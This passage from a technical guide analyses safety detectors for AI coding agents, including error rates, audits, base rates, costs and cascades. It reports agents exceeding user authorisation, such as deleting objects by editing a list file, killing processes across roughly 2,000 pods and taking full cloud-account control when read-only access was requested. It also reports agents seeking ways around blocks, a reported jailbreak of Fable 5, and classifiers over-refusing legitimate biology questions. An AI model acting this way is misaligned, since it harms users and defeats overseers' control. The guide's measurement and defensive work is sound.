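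Related test cases can make a benchmark look larger than it is. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether guard models recognise that a user may have authorised an operation in one situation and not in another. It has 160 test inputs, but they come from 40 scenarios, each with four versions of what the user authorised. A guard that misinterprets a scenario may get all four versions wrong. An observed error rate of 10% would have a 95% interval of about 6% to 16% with 160 independent cases, and about 4% to 23% with 40. (Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples.) The effective number of independent cases is between 40 and 160. The benchmark's documentation distinguishes inputs from independent scenarios.

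Test items can leak into development too. Another test in the same study has 1,215 inputs, 89 of which overlap with an earlier pilot. The researchers collected new answers for all of them, so no pilot answers entered the scores. But what they learned from the pilot could still have influenced how they set up the test.

The study is stricter about failed outputs, which it keeps in the totals. One guard model, PolicyGuard, gave an invalid answer to 67 of the 160 inputs. Dropping those cases would have hidden a failure that matters in use, because a system has to allow or block an action even when its detector gives an invalid answer.

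### Auto mode's three test sets

Anthropic tested the full auto mode pipeline on three separate sets of cases. On 10,000 tool calls from the company's employees, the false positive rate was 0.4%, or about 40 wrong blocks. With so many cases, the 95% interval is narrow, from about 0.3% to 0.5%.

The figure may not apply to other users, because employees of the company that makes the tool may write clearer instructions than most people or do different work. Anthropic also doesn't say how it determined which calls were benign, or whether the 10,000 include calls that never reach the classifier, such as file searches. If they do, the classifier wrongly blocks a larger share of the actions it reviews than the figure indicates.

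Unsafe actions were much harder to collect. The 52 real overeager actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. If the 17% miss rate means the detector missed 9 of the 52, the 95% interval is about 9% to 30%, so the true rate on such cases could be anywhere from about half to nearly twice the published one.

The published figures may not come from simple counts, however. Anthropic gives the miss rate of the quick first pass as 6.6%, but no whole number of misses out of 52 cases produces that figure. Three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic may have averaged several runs, since a language model can give different verdicts on the same case. Averaging would reduce the effect of that randomness, but it would not make up for having only 52 cases.

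Anthropic also used the 52 cases to tune the first pass and to compare different inputs for the classifier, so the result may be somewhat better than the system would achieve on new cases. The set includes only cases that someone noticed, so it would miss harmful actions that looked routine to both the employee and whoever reviewed the session later. Those are probably also the hardest cases for a classifier to detect.

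The 5.7% miss rate on 1,000 generated attempts to smuggle data out has a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 7%. This estimate is more precise than the one from the real overeager actions, but it applies only to attempts that resemble the generated ones.

Anthropic later handled the tuning problem better. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the successful ones. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on attacks it had held back. Auto mode caught about half of the held-back attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and held-back attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on the held-back attacks is the stronger evidence, because Anthropic could not have tuned the classifier to them. Anthropic warns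 against taking 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

### An independent stress test

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on tasks where an agent could easily exceed what the user had authorised. Its benchmark has 128 prompts that ask an agent to cancel computing jobs, delete stored files or code branches, or restart services. Some prompts name one exact target, such as "cancel the stale job job-dev-4812-a", while others are vague about the target or cover a range of tickets. Half of the prompts concern high-impact systems. For each prompt, fixed rules determined which targets the user had authorised.

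The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked in isolated containers with imitation command-line tools. Ji and colleagues extracted 253 actions that changed something and recorded whether auto mode had allowed each one. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unsafe actions and blocked 19.8% of the safe ones. The table breaks these results down by task.

| Task | Unsafe actions | Missed | Safe actions | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
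| Cancelling jobs | 32 | 17 (53%) | 57 | 6 (11%) |
| Deleting stored files | 84 | 78 (93%) | 4 | 1 (25%) |
| Deleting branches | 22 | 17 (77%) | 10 | 2 (20%) |
| Restarting services | 4 | 3 (75%) | 40 | 13 (33%) |
| All tasks | 142 | 115 (81%) | 111 | 22 (20%) |

Part of the gap between 17% and 81% comes from actions that the classifier never reviewed. Auto mode lets an agent edit files inside the project folder without review. Of the 253 actions, 93 were such edits, and 51 of those were unsafe. Nearly all of the 51 changed one file, in which the benchmark kept its list of stored objects. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting an object, it removed the object's entry from the list instead.

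In the benchmark, removing the entry from the local list counted as deleting the object, although the same edit would delete nothing in an ordinary cloud storage service. But some projects contain files that control live systems, and the exemption is harder to justify for those files. A developer who copies this design should check whether any file in the exempt folder affects anything outside it.

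The exemption does not explain all the errors, because the classifier also erred on the 160 actions it did review. It missed 64 of the 91 unsafe ones (70.3%) and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. The choice of tasks probably accounts for most of this. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed forbidden targets next to permitted ones, so the commands to cancel the right job and a colleague's job might differ by a few characters. The classifier also did not see the agent's tool results, so it may have lacked the listing that showed who owned each job.

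The classifier caught more unsafe actions on high-impact systems than on low-impact ones, but it also blocked 34.8% of safe actions, compared with 9.2% on low-impact systems. These results also suggest that it responded more to how dangerous an action looked than to whether the user had authorised it. Anthropic had found much the same pattern in its own missed detections.

The two tests also define an unsafe action differently. Ji and colleagues counted any action that touched an unauthorised target, however little harm it did, while Anthropic used cases that somebody had objected to or flagged. In the stress test, a language model (Claude Opus) labelled each action according to the rules. A person independently labelled 50 of the actions and agreed with the model on 44. The disagreements were about file edits, including whether editing a file instead of using the proper command made an otherwise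 authorised change unsafe.

The overall miss rate depends on the mix of tasks, as it did in the DARPA data. Deleting stored files accounted for 84 of the 142 unsafe actions, and without that task the miss rate would be 64%. The mix can also create apparent trends. Over all tasks, auto mode missed 94.4% of unsafe actions when the prompt named a single target and 77.6% when it covered the widest range, which suggests that the classifier is better at spotting bulk operations. But within job cancellation alone, the miss rate went from 57% to 46% and back to 58% as the range widened, so Ji and colleagues treat the trend as exploratory.

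They also state that their figures and Anthropic's are not directly comparable. For everyday programming, 17% is the better starting point, despite the small sample. Someone who lets an agent clean up shared infrastructure on vague instructions should expect a figure closer to the stress test's. Both sets of figures describe auto mode in spring 2026, before Anthropic gave the classifier more context and a newer model. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) uses a similar design with 69 kinds of task and 2,208 prompts, so repeating the experiment on those prompts would give results that depend much less on any one task.

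Outsiders who test a commercial detector may not be testing exactly what its customers use. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compared Anthropic's auto mode with other approval systems, but ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, with Anthropic's rules and instructions. The scores therefore do not describe the product as Anthropic supplies it.

*Ajar* (2026) tested auto mode inside Claude Code by telling the agent which call to make and recording the verdict. When the researchers put this instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call, presumably because the user appeared to be asking for it. To get meaningful verdicts, they moved the instruction to the system prompt (the background instructions the agent receives before a session). The agent did not make every call it was told to make, so auto mode was scored on fewer cases than the other defences.

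### Measuring a detector in use

A developer can avoid many of these problems by measuring the detector on the traffic it will handle. In a shadow deployment, the detector scores live cases but its verdicts have no effect. People label a sample of the cases. The developer learns how many alerts each threshold would produce per day, and can compare thresholds on the same traffic before anyone has to deal with a false alarm.

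Since the new detector blocks nothing during this period, the existing safeguards have to stay in place. They also affect the data, so if users approve each command by hand, the log should include the commands they refuse and those the agent proposes but abandons. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that recording only executed actions creates survivorship bias because it leaves out abandoned proposals. A shadow deployment also can't show how an agent would react to being blocked. It might find a safer method or a worse one.

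Even a good measurement goes out of date because detectors and the systems around them change, a problem called drift. Auto mode's classifier first ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default, and the agents it reviews have also changed. Its users have changed even more. The 0.4% false positive rate was measured among Anthropic's employees, but in October 2026 the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on three of its plans. Many of the new users will presumably ask for things that Anthropic's engineers seldom request.

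To notice drift, developers need to run a fixed set of labelled cases after every update, which shows whether the detector has changed. They also need to label fresh cases regularly, because the fixed set can't show whether the traffic has changed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends keeping a separate record for each class of action, since restarting a service and deleting a branch carry different risks. Separate records also keep developers from mistaking a change in the mix of actions for a change in the detector.

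The share of cases a detector flags is easy to track because it needs no labels, but hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included at least one block, and calls this evidence that auto mode is doing real work. False alarms alone could produce the same figure. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of safe actions and its errors are independent, about 10% of sessions with 26 safe actions will contain at least one false alarm. Someone has to review the blocked actions to find out which explanation is right.

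Reviewing only the flagged cases gives the precision but not the miss rate. In the opening example of 100,000 actions, reviewers who read all 483 flags would learn that 83 were correct, but they would not see the 17 unsafe actions among the 99,517 that the detector did not flag. If the developer then retrained the detector on the reviewers' labels, the training data would include no examples of the unsafe actions it had missed.

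Anthropic's study of real sessions from May and June 2026 has a related weakness. The company compared auto mode sessions with sessions where people approved actions by hand, using only sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged. A language model graded them for harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the manual ones.

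These percentages do not measure how often such harm occurs across all sessions. The comparison is fair only if the pipeline detects harm equally well in both groups. Anthropic's pipeline and its auto mode classifier might miss the same kinds of action, in which case the study would rarely include harm that got past auto mode, and auto mode would look safer than it was. People also choose which mode to use, and some may prefer manual approval for their riskiest work.

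### Auditing the cases nobody flagged

The direct way to find misses is to label a random sample of unflagged cases. The difficulty is that misses are so rare among them. Suppose a detector leaves a million actions unflagged, and reviewers check 3,000 of them at random and find nothing unsafe. If a share $p$ of the unflagged actions is unsafe, the chance of finding none in 3,000 is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The largest $p$ that still gives this result at least a 5% chance satisfies

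$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

The clean audit is therefore compatible with up to 1,000 misses in the million. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the error rate at about $3/n$ after $n$ cases with no errors. To lower the limit to 100 misses in a million, reviewers would have to check 30,000 actions without finding a miss.

*CertClaim* (2026) compares methods for checking whether a coding service runs the model it claims to run. One method raised no false alarms in 42 honest cases and another raised none in 84, but the upper limits on their false positive rates are 8.4% and 4.3%. These limits are about $3.7/n$ rather than $3/n$ because the study uses two-sided intervals.

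An audit that finds no misses may prove little, as auto mode's published error rates show. Assume again that one action in a thousand is unsafe. Out of a million actions, the classifier would catch 830 of the 1,000 unsafe ones and miss 170. A random audit of 3,000 unflagged actions would have about a 60% chance of finding none of the 170. After such an audit, the developer could conclude only that there were probably fewer than 1,000 misses. Since the classifier caught 830 unsafe actions, its miss rate could be as high as about 55%.

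Sampling by score makes better use of the reviewers' time. Unsafe cases that a detector misses often score just below the threshold, so reviewers check a larger share of the high-scoring unflagged cases than of the rest. To estimate the total number of misses, the developer weights each reviewed case by the inverse of its chance of selection. If reviewers check one in 27 cases in the high-scoring group, each miss they find there counts as 27.

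Auto mode outputs no score, but the actions that its quick first pass flags and its second pass then allows could serve as the high-scoring group. On Anthropic's figures, that group would contain about 81,000 of the million actions and about 104 of the 170 misses. An audit of 3,000 actions from this group would find about four misses on average, compared with about 0.5 for an audit of 3,000 drawn from all the actions auto mode allows. These figures are uncertain because they rest on 52 cases, but auditing this group would still find more misses even if the estimates were considerably off.

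The other 66 misses would be among the more than 900,000 actions that the first pass did not flag and the second pass therefore never reviewed. An audit that left out these actions could not estimate how many misses they contain. If reviewers divided their 3,000 checks equally between the two groups and found no misses in the larger one, the upper limit for that group would be about 1,800 misses, which is higher than the limit from a simple random audit. A single miss found in that group would add about 600 to the estimated total. Scores from a second detector that uses different inputs may help reviewers find some of these misses, provided the two detectors do not tend to miss the same actions.

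## Setting the threshold from base rates and costs

To set a detector's threshold, the developer needs to know its error rates and estimate how common unsafe cases are and how much each kind of error costs.

### How the base rate limits precision

Bayes' rule gives a detector's precision from its base rate $b$, miss rate $m$ and false positive rate $f$. Out of all cases, a share $b(1-m)$ is unsafe and flagged, and a share $(1-b)f$ is safe and flagged. Precision is therefore

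$$\text{precision} = \frac{b(1-m)}{b(1-m) + (1-b)f}$$

The best-known application of this formula to security is Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Axelsson assumed a small site whose computers write a million audit records (log entries) a day, with two intrusions a day that each affect ten records, so 2 in 100,000 records belong to an intrusion. A detector that catches all the intrusive records and flags only 1 in 100,000 harmless ones produces 20 true alerts and about 10 false ones a day, so about two in three alerts are real. If it catches 70% of the intrusive records with the same false-alarm rate, precision falls to 58%. If it catches all of them but flags 1 in 1,000 harmless records, precision is about 2%.

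The daily number of false alarms can look acceptable even when precision is very low. Axelsson grouped a day's records into 100,000 events, so a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 means about 100 false alarms. One security officer could in theory investigate them all, but would find at most two real intrusions, and Axelsson expected the officer to stop paying attention. He recommended judging false alarms against the number of intrusions an operator expects to find. By that standard, most of the published detectors he compared had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, though a few came close to meeting it. He acknowledged that his base rate was an assumption.

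The same calculation for AI agents also needs an assumed base rate. Suppose a company checks a million agent actions a day and 1 in 10,000 is unsafe. A detector with auto mode's published error rates, which Anthropic measured on its own employees' work, would catch 83 of the 100 unsafe actions. It would also flag 0.4% of the 999,900 safe ones, or about 4,000. Only 83 of the roughly 4,100 alerts would be real, a precision of 2%. Spending five minutes reviewing each alert would take about 340 hours a day, or full-time work for more than 40 people.

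Catching all 100 unsafe actions would barely change the precision, raising it to 2.4%. To match Axelsson's figure of two real alerts in three, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 24,000, roughly a hundredth of its current level.

Odds make it easy to repeat the calculation for other base rates. A flag multiplies the odds that an action is unsafe by $(1-m)/f$, which is about 208 for auto mode. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, odds of 1 to 9,999 become about 1 to 48. Precision is 17% at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 (as in the opening example) and 0.2% at 1 in 100,000.

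### When flagging is worth the cost

A precision of 2% sounds hopeless, but it can be good enough if misses are expensive and false alarms are cheap. Let $p$ be the probability that a particular case is unsafe, $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of a miss. Flagging the case has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_F$, because the flag is a mistake only if the case is safe. Letting it through has an expected cost of $pC_M$. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

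$$pC_M \ge (1-p)C_F, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p \ge \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general theory of decisions in which different errors carry different penalties. Its decision rule requires a calibrated probability, meaning that about 20% of the cases scored 0.2 are unsafe, and likewise for other scores.

Suppose a miss costs \$5,000. If a false alarm only makes the agent retry, at a cost of \$1, the threshold is 1/5,001, or about 0.0002. If a false alarm leads to a review that costs \$50 in staff time and delay, the threshold is 50/5,050, or about 0.01. An action with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the loss has an expected cost of \$5, which justifies a \$1 retry but not a \$50 review.

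Reviews also cost money when the flagged action turns out to be unsafe. Including that cost raises the review threshold only from 0.0099 to 0.01. The reviewer's accuracy has a larger effect. If reviewers stop only half of the unsafe actions they see, each review prevents half as much harm, and the threshold doubles to 0.02.

In the example of a million actions, reviewing all 4,083 alerts would cost about \$204,000 a day. If the reviewers made no mistakes, they would prevent 83 losses worth \$415,000, so the reviews would be worth paying for even though 98% of the alerts were false. If fewer than about 1 in 20,000 actions were unsafe, the reviews would cost more than they saved. If each alert instead triggered a block that cost only a \$1 retry, blocking would be worthwhile even if just one action in a million were unsafe. A developer with a cheap response therefore needs only a very rough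 estimate of the base rate.

Base rates and costs can also substitute for each other. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) show that the best classifier depends only on the ratio

$$\frac{b\,C_M}{(1-b)\,C_F}$$

Doubling the cost of a miss thus has the same effect on the best setting as doubling the odds that a case is unsafe.

Using auto mode's quick first pass alone would be more cautious than using the full classifier. According to Anthropic, the first pass flags 8.5% of safe actions and misses 6.6% of unsafe ones. If a miss costs \$5,000 and a false alarm costs \$1, the first pass alone would be cheaper than the full classifier when more than about 1 in 6,400 actions are unsafe. If a false alarm costs \$50, it would be cheaper only when more than about 1 in 130 are unsafe. The exact crossover points are uncertain because the miss rates come from so few cases.

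### What different responses cost

The cost of a false alarm depends mostly on what the system does after a flag.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | How an unsafe case can still cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A little attention | The user or agent ignores it |
| Blocked action | A retry, or a question to the user | The agent finds another way to do the same thing |
| Refusal | A lost answer, or a poorer one from a weaker model | The user rephrases the request |
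| Human review | Staff time and delay | The reviewer approves it |
| Account ban | Loss of access to the service | The user opens another account |
| Report to authorities | A possible investigation of an innocent person | The authorities don't act in time |

Warnings suit cases where the evidence is weak and stopping would waste a lot of work. For example, if the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode flags work that one agent has done for another, Claude Code still delivers the results but puts a security warning before them.

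Blocking an action costs more than a warning, but the harm it prevents can be very large. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of programs on a computing cluster) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of graphics processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. In another case, someone had asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full control of the cloud account. Anthropic selected these examples, so they don't show how often such actions occur, but they do suggest that \$5,000 is far too low an estimate of the cost of some misses.

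Because losses vary so much, using one threshold for every action is wasteful. If a miss could cost \$500,000, a \$50 review is worthwhile once the probability that the action is unsafe reaches 1 in 10,000. Some users of auto mode already make such distinctions. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a cloud engineer at Gusto says he checks every call by hand when an agent works on production systems. He weighs the time saved against what the agent could get wrong and "how catastrophic that would be". An engineering manager at the health technology company Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

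Refusals have affected many legitimate users. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that screen requests about biology and cybersecurity. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. People asking about their symptoms or laboratory results got answers from a weaker model. This "fallback" disrupts users less than an outright refusal, but they still don't get the model they chose.

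In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on more detailed rules about what to allow, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. If the new version still catches every request the old one caught that Anthropic still wants to block, those requests made up at most about 15% of the earlier flags. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests and professional research with dangerous uses, but gives no miss rate. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for much professional research.

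The errors also fell unevenly across users. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Fable 5 switched to a weaker model at the start of nearly every session on his account, even when he typed "Hello", according to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. This is one user's report, and the cause is unclear. For its later Opus models, Anthropic warns that the classifiers also read stored memory, files and search results, so text the user never typed can cause a fallback. A user whose files keep triggering the classifier may lose access to the better model altogether, even if the average false positive rate is low.

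Account bans do more damage because they cut off all access at once. Anthropic (2025) reported that it banned 690,000 accounts between January and June 2025, received 35,000 appeals and overturned 1,000 bans. For the second half of the year, it reported 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. About 3% of appeals succeeded in each period.

The 3% success rate for appeals doesn't measure the share of all bans that were wrong, because most banned users never appealed. If users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned at the same rate, about 20,000 bans in the first half of 2025 were wrong. The true number could be lower, since innocent people have more reason to appeal, or higher if Anthropic rejected valid appeals. The figures also don't show how many bans began with a learned detector.

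A developer can wait for more evidence before banning someone. Suppose 1 user in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector flags 83% of a malicious user's requests and 0.4% of everyone else's. After one flagged request, the probability that the user is malicious is 2%. After two in a row, it is 81%, provided the detector's errors are independent. They often aren't, because if a virologist's harmless question triggers the detector, the next one is likely to trigger it for the same reason.

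Counting flags without counting the requests between them would also be a mistake. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, an innocent user who sends 1,000 requests can expect four flags, so a fixed limit of three would eventually ban many of the heaviest users. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* studies rules for how long to wait before acting on a signal about a possible hacker. In its simulations, a fairly simple waiting rule did better than acting after a fixed number of signals.

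Reports to authorities need the strongest evidence. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second. It uses hash-matching to find abuse images among users' uploads, comparing each file's digital fingerprint with those of known images. This is closer to signature detection than to a learned detector, and such a precise method makes sense where a false alarm could lead the police to an innocent person.

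### False alarms over a long session

A low false positive rate per action can still cause frequent interruptions, because an agent may need hundreds of checks in one session. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in $n$ checks of safe actions is $1-(1-f)^n$. For 200 checks at 0.4%,

$$1 - 0.996^{200} \approx 0.55$$

More than half of such sessions would therefore contain at least one false block. If every block ended the session, auto mode would be nearly useless for long tasks. One engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, told Vorwerck that an agent he started at 10 p.m. had worked until 5 a.m.

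Anthropic's solution is to deny the action and let the agent look for another way. At \$1 per retry, the expected cost of false blocks over 200 checks is about 80 cents. If a false block instead ended a session worth \$200, the expected loss would be about \$110.

Letting the agent continue also gives it more chances to do something unsafe, which is why auto mode pauses and asks the user after three consecutive denials or 20 in a session. Suppose an agent keeps trying unsafe variations of the same step, and the classifier misses each with a probability of 17%. If the misses are independent, the classifier has a $0.83^3$, or 57%, chance of blocking all three attempts, so the agent has a 43% chance of getting one through before auto mode pauses. But the classifier may judge similar commands alike, which would make some agents easier to stop and others harder.

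If errors were independent, a false-block rate of 0.4% would produce three false blocks in a row in only about one in 80,000 sessions of 200 checks. When a session does reach that limit, either the agent keeps attempting something unsafe or the classifier keeps making the same mistake. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. An agent that needs to write to a team's cloud storage may therefore trigger the same false alarm repeatedly until an administrator adds the storage to the list of trusted systems.

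Such repetition changes how many sessions are affected. If false blocks always came in groups of three and the overall rate stayed at 0.4%, only about 23% of 200-check sessions would contain any, but each of those sessions would reach the limit and stop for the user. Clustering like this, or short sessions, may explain why only about 10% of sessions at Gusto have a denial, far below 55%.

The limit of 20 has the opposite weakness because it counts denials over the whole session, however long that lasts. About 5,000 safe actions are enough, on average, to reach it through false alarms alone. Users can't change either limit. Automatic review restarts when the user approves the action that auto mode prompts them about.

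In an unattended session, the agent has nobody to ask. In Anthropic's original design, reaching a limit ended the process. According to its current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. This avoids losing a night's work to false alarms, but the limits no longer stop an unattended agent that keeps looking for a way around a block.

### Where the cost rule breaks down

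Many detectors produce scores that look like probabilities but aren't calibrated. A common reason is that developers train on a much higher proportion of unsafe examples than the detector will meet in use. If half of the training examples were unsafe, and the detector learned to give correct probabilities for that mixture, a score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 that a case is unsafe. If only 1 in 10,000 real cases is unsafe, the same evidence gives odds of 1 to 101, or a probability of about 1%.

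The developer can correct for this by moving the threshold on the raw score. In the example where a miss costs \$5,000, the threshold becomes about 0.67 when a false alarm costs \$1 and 0.99 when it costs \$50. A developer who applied the 0.01 threshold directly to the raw scores would flag far too much. Elkan also proved how to change the proportion of safe training examples so that an ordinary classifier makes the right decisions, but argued that doing so has little effect on some standard learning methods.

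scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, part of the guide to a widely used machine-learning library, says a developer can use the cost ratio directly if the model is calibrated and the data are representative and plentiful. Otherwise, it is safer to try many thresholds on labelled cases and choose the one with the lowest total cost. Very low thresholds are hard to check either way. Among cases with a true probability of 0.0002, only 1 in 5,000 is unsafe, so reviewers would have to label 50,000 of them to find about ten.

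The base rate may also differ between groups of users. An Anthropic verification programme gives life-science professionals access to several models with more permissive biology safeguards. A verified researcher is presumably less likely to be planning an attack than an anonymous user who asks the same question, and wrongly refusing the researcher does more harm. Both differences justify a higher threshold, but an attacker who obtained a verified account would also benefit from it.

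The rule is of little use when a miss could be catastrophic. Suppose a developer values a biological attack at \$10 billion and a refused answer at \$1. The threshold is then one in ten billion, and no test can show whether a classifier's probabilities are accurate at that level. In practice, following the rule means blocking the whole subject, which is close to what Anthropic did with biology at first. Assuming a loss ten times larger would make the threshold ten times lower without any new evidence. The rule also minimises the average cost, which makes sense for thousands of small losses but less so for one that nobody could recover from. A developer facing such a loss can instead set the highest miss rate it will accept in testing, then choose the detector that meets it with the fewest false alarms.

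Anthropic sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says Fable 5 had a much larger one than any earlier model. The margin is partly meant to limit the harm from small failures. If a user finds a wording that just gets past the classifier, the request it unlocks is likely to be one of these harmless ones. The simple cost rule omits this benefit because it treats each request separately and ignores attempts to evade the detector.

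People may also disagree about how serious a miss is. Days after Fable 5 was released, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had got past the model's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model had written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that weaker models could do the same, which would make the direct harm small. But the government imposed export controls on June 12. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for everyone, and Fable 5 didn't return until July 1.

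According to Anthropic, most of the harm from this miss came from the response to it. Someone who counted only the direct harm would set a much higher threshold than someone who also counted nearly three weeks without the model. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. Users therefore face continuing disruption to prevent something Anthropic considers low-risk.

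Limited staff can make a correctly calculated threshold impractical. In the earlier example, reviewing 4,083 alerts a day was worth the money, but ten people working eight hours each could review only 960. The developer should then rank cases by the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. A 1% chance of destroying a \$100,000 database has an expected cost of \$1,000 and should come before a 10% chance of losing a \$100 file. If reviewers run out of time at cases with an expected cost of \$400, the working threshold for a \$5,000 loss rises from 1% to 8%. Cases below the threshold need a response that takes less staff time, such as an automatic block with a chance to retry, or a more careful detector that can clear most of the false alarms before a person sees them.

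## Combining cheap and careful detectors in stages

A detector that is accurate enough to act on may take too much compute to run on every case. A cascade runs a detector that needs little compute on every case, and a more careful one only on the cases that the first one flags.

### Why the first stage can raise so many false alarms

The first stage scores each case. If the score is below a low threshold, the system allows the case without running the careful detector. Otherwise, the case goes to the careful detector in the second stage, and in the basic design the system blocks it only if that detector flags it too.

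A false alarm in the first stage therefore uses some computing and adds a short delay, and the user usually notices nothing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to escalating a request to a manager instead of declining it. Under the cost rule from the previous section, false alarms with such minor effects justify a low threshold, so the first stage can flag many safe cases in order to miss few unsafe ones.

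Let $f_1$ and $m_1$ be the first stage's false positive rate and miss rate. Let $r$ be the share of its false alarms that the second stage also flags, and $s$ the share of the unsafe cases it caught that the second stage releases. The rates for the whole cascade are

$$f = f_1 r, \qquad m = m_1 + (1-m_1)s$$

Adding a second stage can thus only lower the false positive rate and only raise the miss rate.

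Both $r$ and $s$ describe the second stage on cases that the first has flagged. A developer who tests the two detectors separately and multiplies their false positive rates assumes that their errors are independent. If each flags 1% of safe cases, this gives an estimate of 0.01% for the pair. But suppose that all the false alarms come from a difficult 2% of safe cases, such as virology homework, and that each detector flags a random half of those. Each still has a false positive rate of 1%, but a quarter of the difficult cases are flagged by both, so the cascade blocks 0.5% of safe cases, or 50 times the estimate.

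By contrast, correlation between the detectors' errors lowers the cascade's miss rate. Two detectors that each miss 10% of unsafe cases would together miss 19% if their errors were independent, but only 10% if they always missed the same cases. The reliable way to find a cascade's error rates is to run the whole cascade on one set of labelled cases.

### Auto mode's two passes

Anthropic did this for Claude Code's auto mode and published the results for the first pass as well as for the full classifier.

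| Test set | First pass alone | Both passes | What the second pass does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 employee tool calls | 8.5% false positives | 0.4% false positives | Clears about 95% of the false alarms |
| 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% missed | 17% missed | Releases about 11% of the actions caught |
| 1,000 generated attempts to smuggle out data | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed | Releases about 4% of the attempts caught |

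The last column follows from the formulas. The second pass upholds 0.4/8.5, or about 5%, of the false alarms. It lets through (17 − 6.6)/(100 − 6.6), or about 11%, of the overeager actions that the first pass caught. The 11% is based on only about five of the 52 actions, so the true share could be quite different.

Neither figure is an error rate for the second pass used alone. The second pass upholds 5% of the first pass's false alarms, which are actions that already looked suspicious. It would probably flag a much smaller share of ordinary actions.

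In the opening example of 100,000 actions, 100 of them unsafe, the first pass would flag about 8,490 safe actions and 93 unsafe ones. Roughly one in 92 of the actions reaching the second pass would therefore be unsafe, compared with one in 1,000 overall. The second pass would clear about 8,090 of the false alarms but also release about ten of the unsafe actions.

The second pass also makes long sessions possible. An agent doing nothing wrong would reach the limit of 20 denials after about 235 checks on average with the first pass alone, compared with about 5,000 with both passes.

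According to Anthropic, both passes receive the same prompt except for the final instruction, which calls for an immediate yes or no in the first pass and careful reasoning in the second. The second pass needs little extra compute because the system can reuse most of the processing it has already done on the prompt. But both passes have the same information, so if the conversation doesn't show who owns a computing job, the second pass can't determine the owner by reasoning more.

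More reasoning may even cause some of the misses. Most of the misses Anthropic examined involved something that resembled the user's permission, and a pass that reasons at length has more opportunity to find it and accept it. This is a guess, since Anthropic doesn't say which pass caused which misses, and the figures it published in August 2026 cover only the full classifier.

### What a cascade saves

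If the first stage costs $c_1$ per case, the second costs $c_2$, and a share $e$ of cases goes on to the second stage, the average cost per case is

$$c = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

In Anthropic's first cascade for its weapons classifiers, the second stage was a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the first was a model about a third of its size and cost. Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal test data, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. If the second stage costs 1 unit to run, the average cost is 0.333 + 0.1 = 0.433 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share they report.

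Running the second stage on everything would use 1 unit of compute, so by this formula the cascade uses 2.3 times less. The reported saving was larger, a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier that Anthropic had tested before. However, that classifier used an older model, and replacing it with the updated second-stage classifier was enough to cut compute by a factor of 3. The cascade accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8. This may differ from 2.3 because the inputs were rounded or because escalated conversations were longer than average. Either way, the newer model and the engineering around it saved more than the cascade did, and a developer who adds a similar first stage to an existing classifier can expect to roughly halve the compute it uses.

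To reduce total compute substantially, the first stage had to use less of it. Halving the escalated share to 5% would have cut the total by only about 12%, because the system would still have had to run the first stage on every case.

### A probe followed by a text classifier

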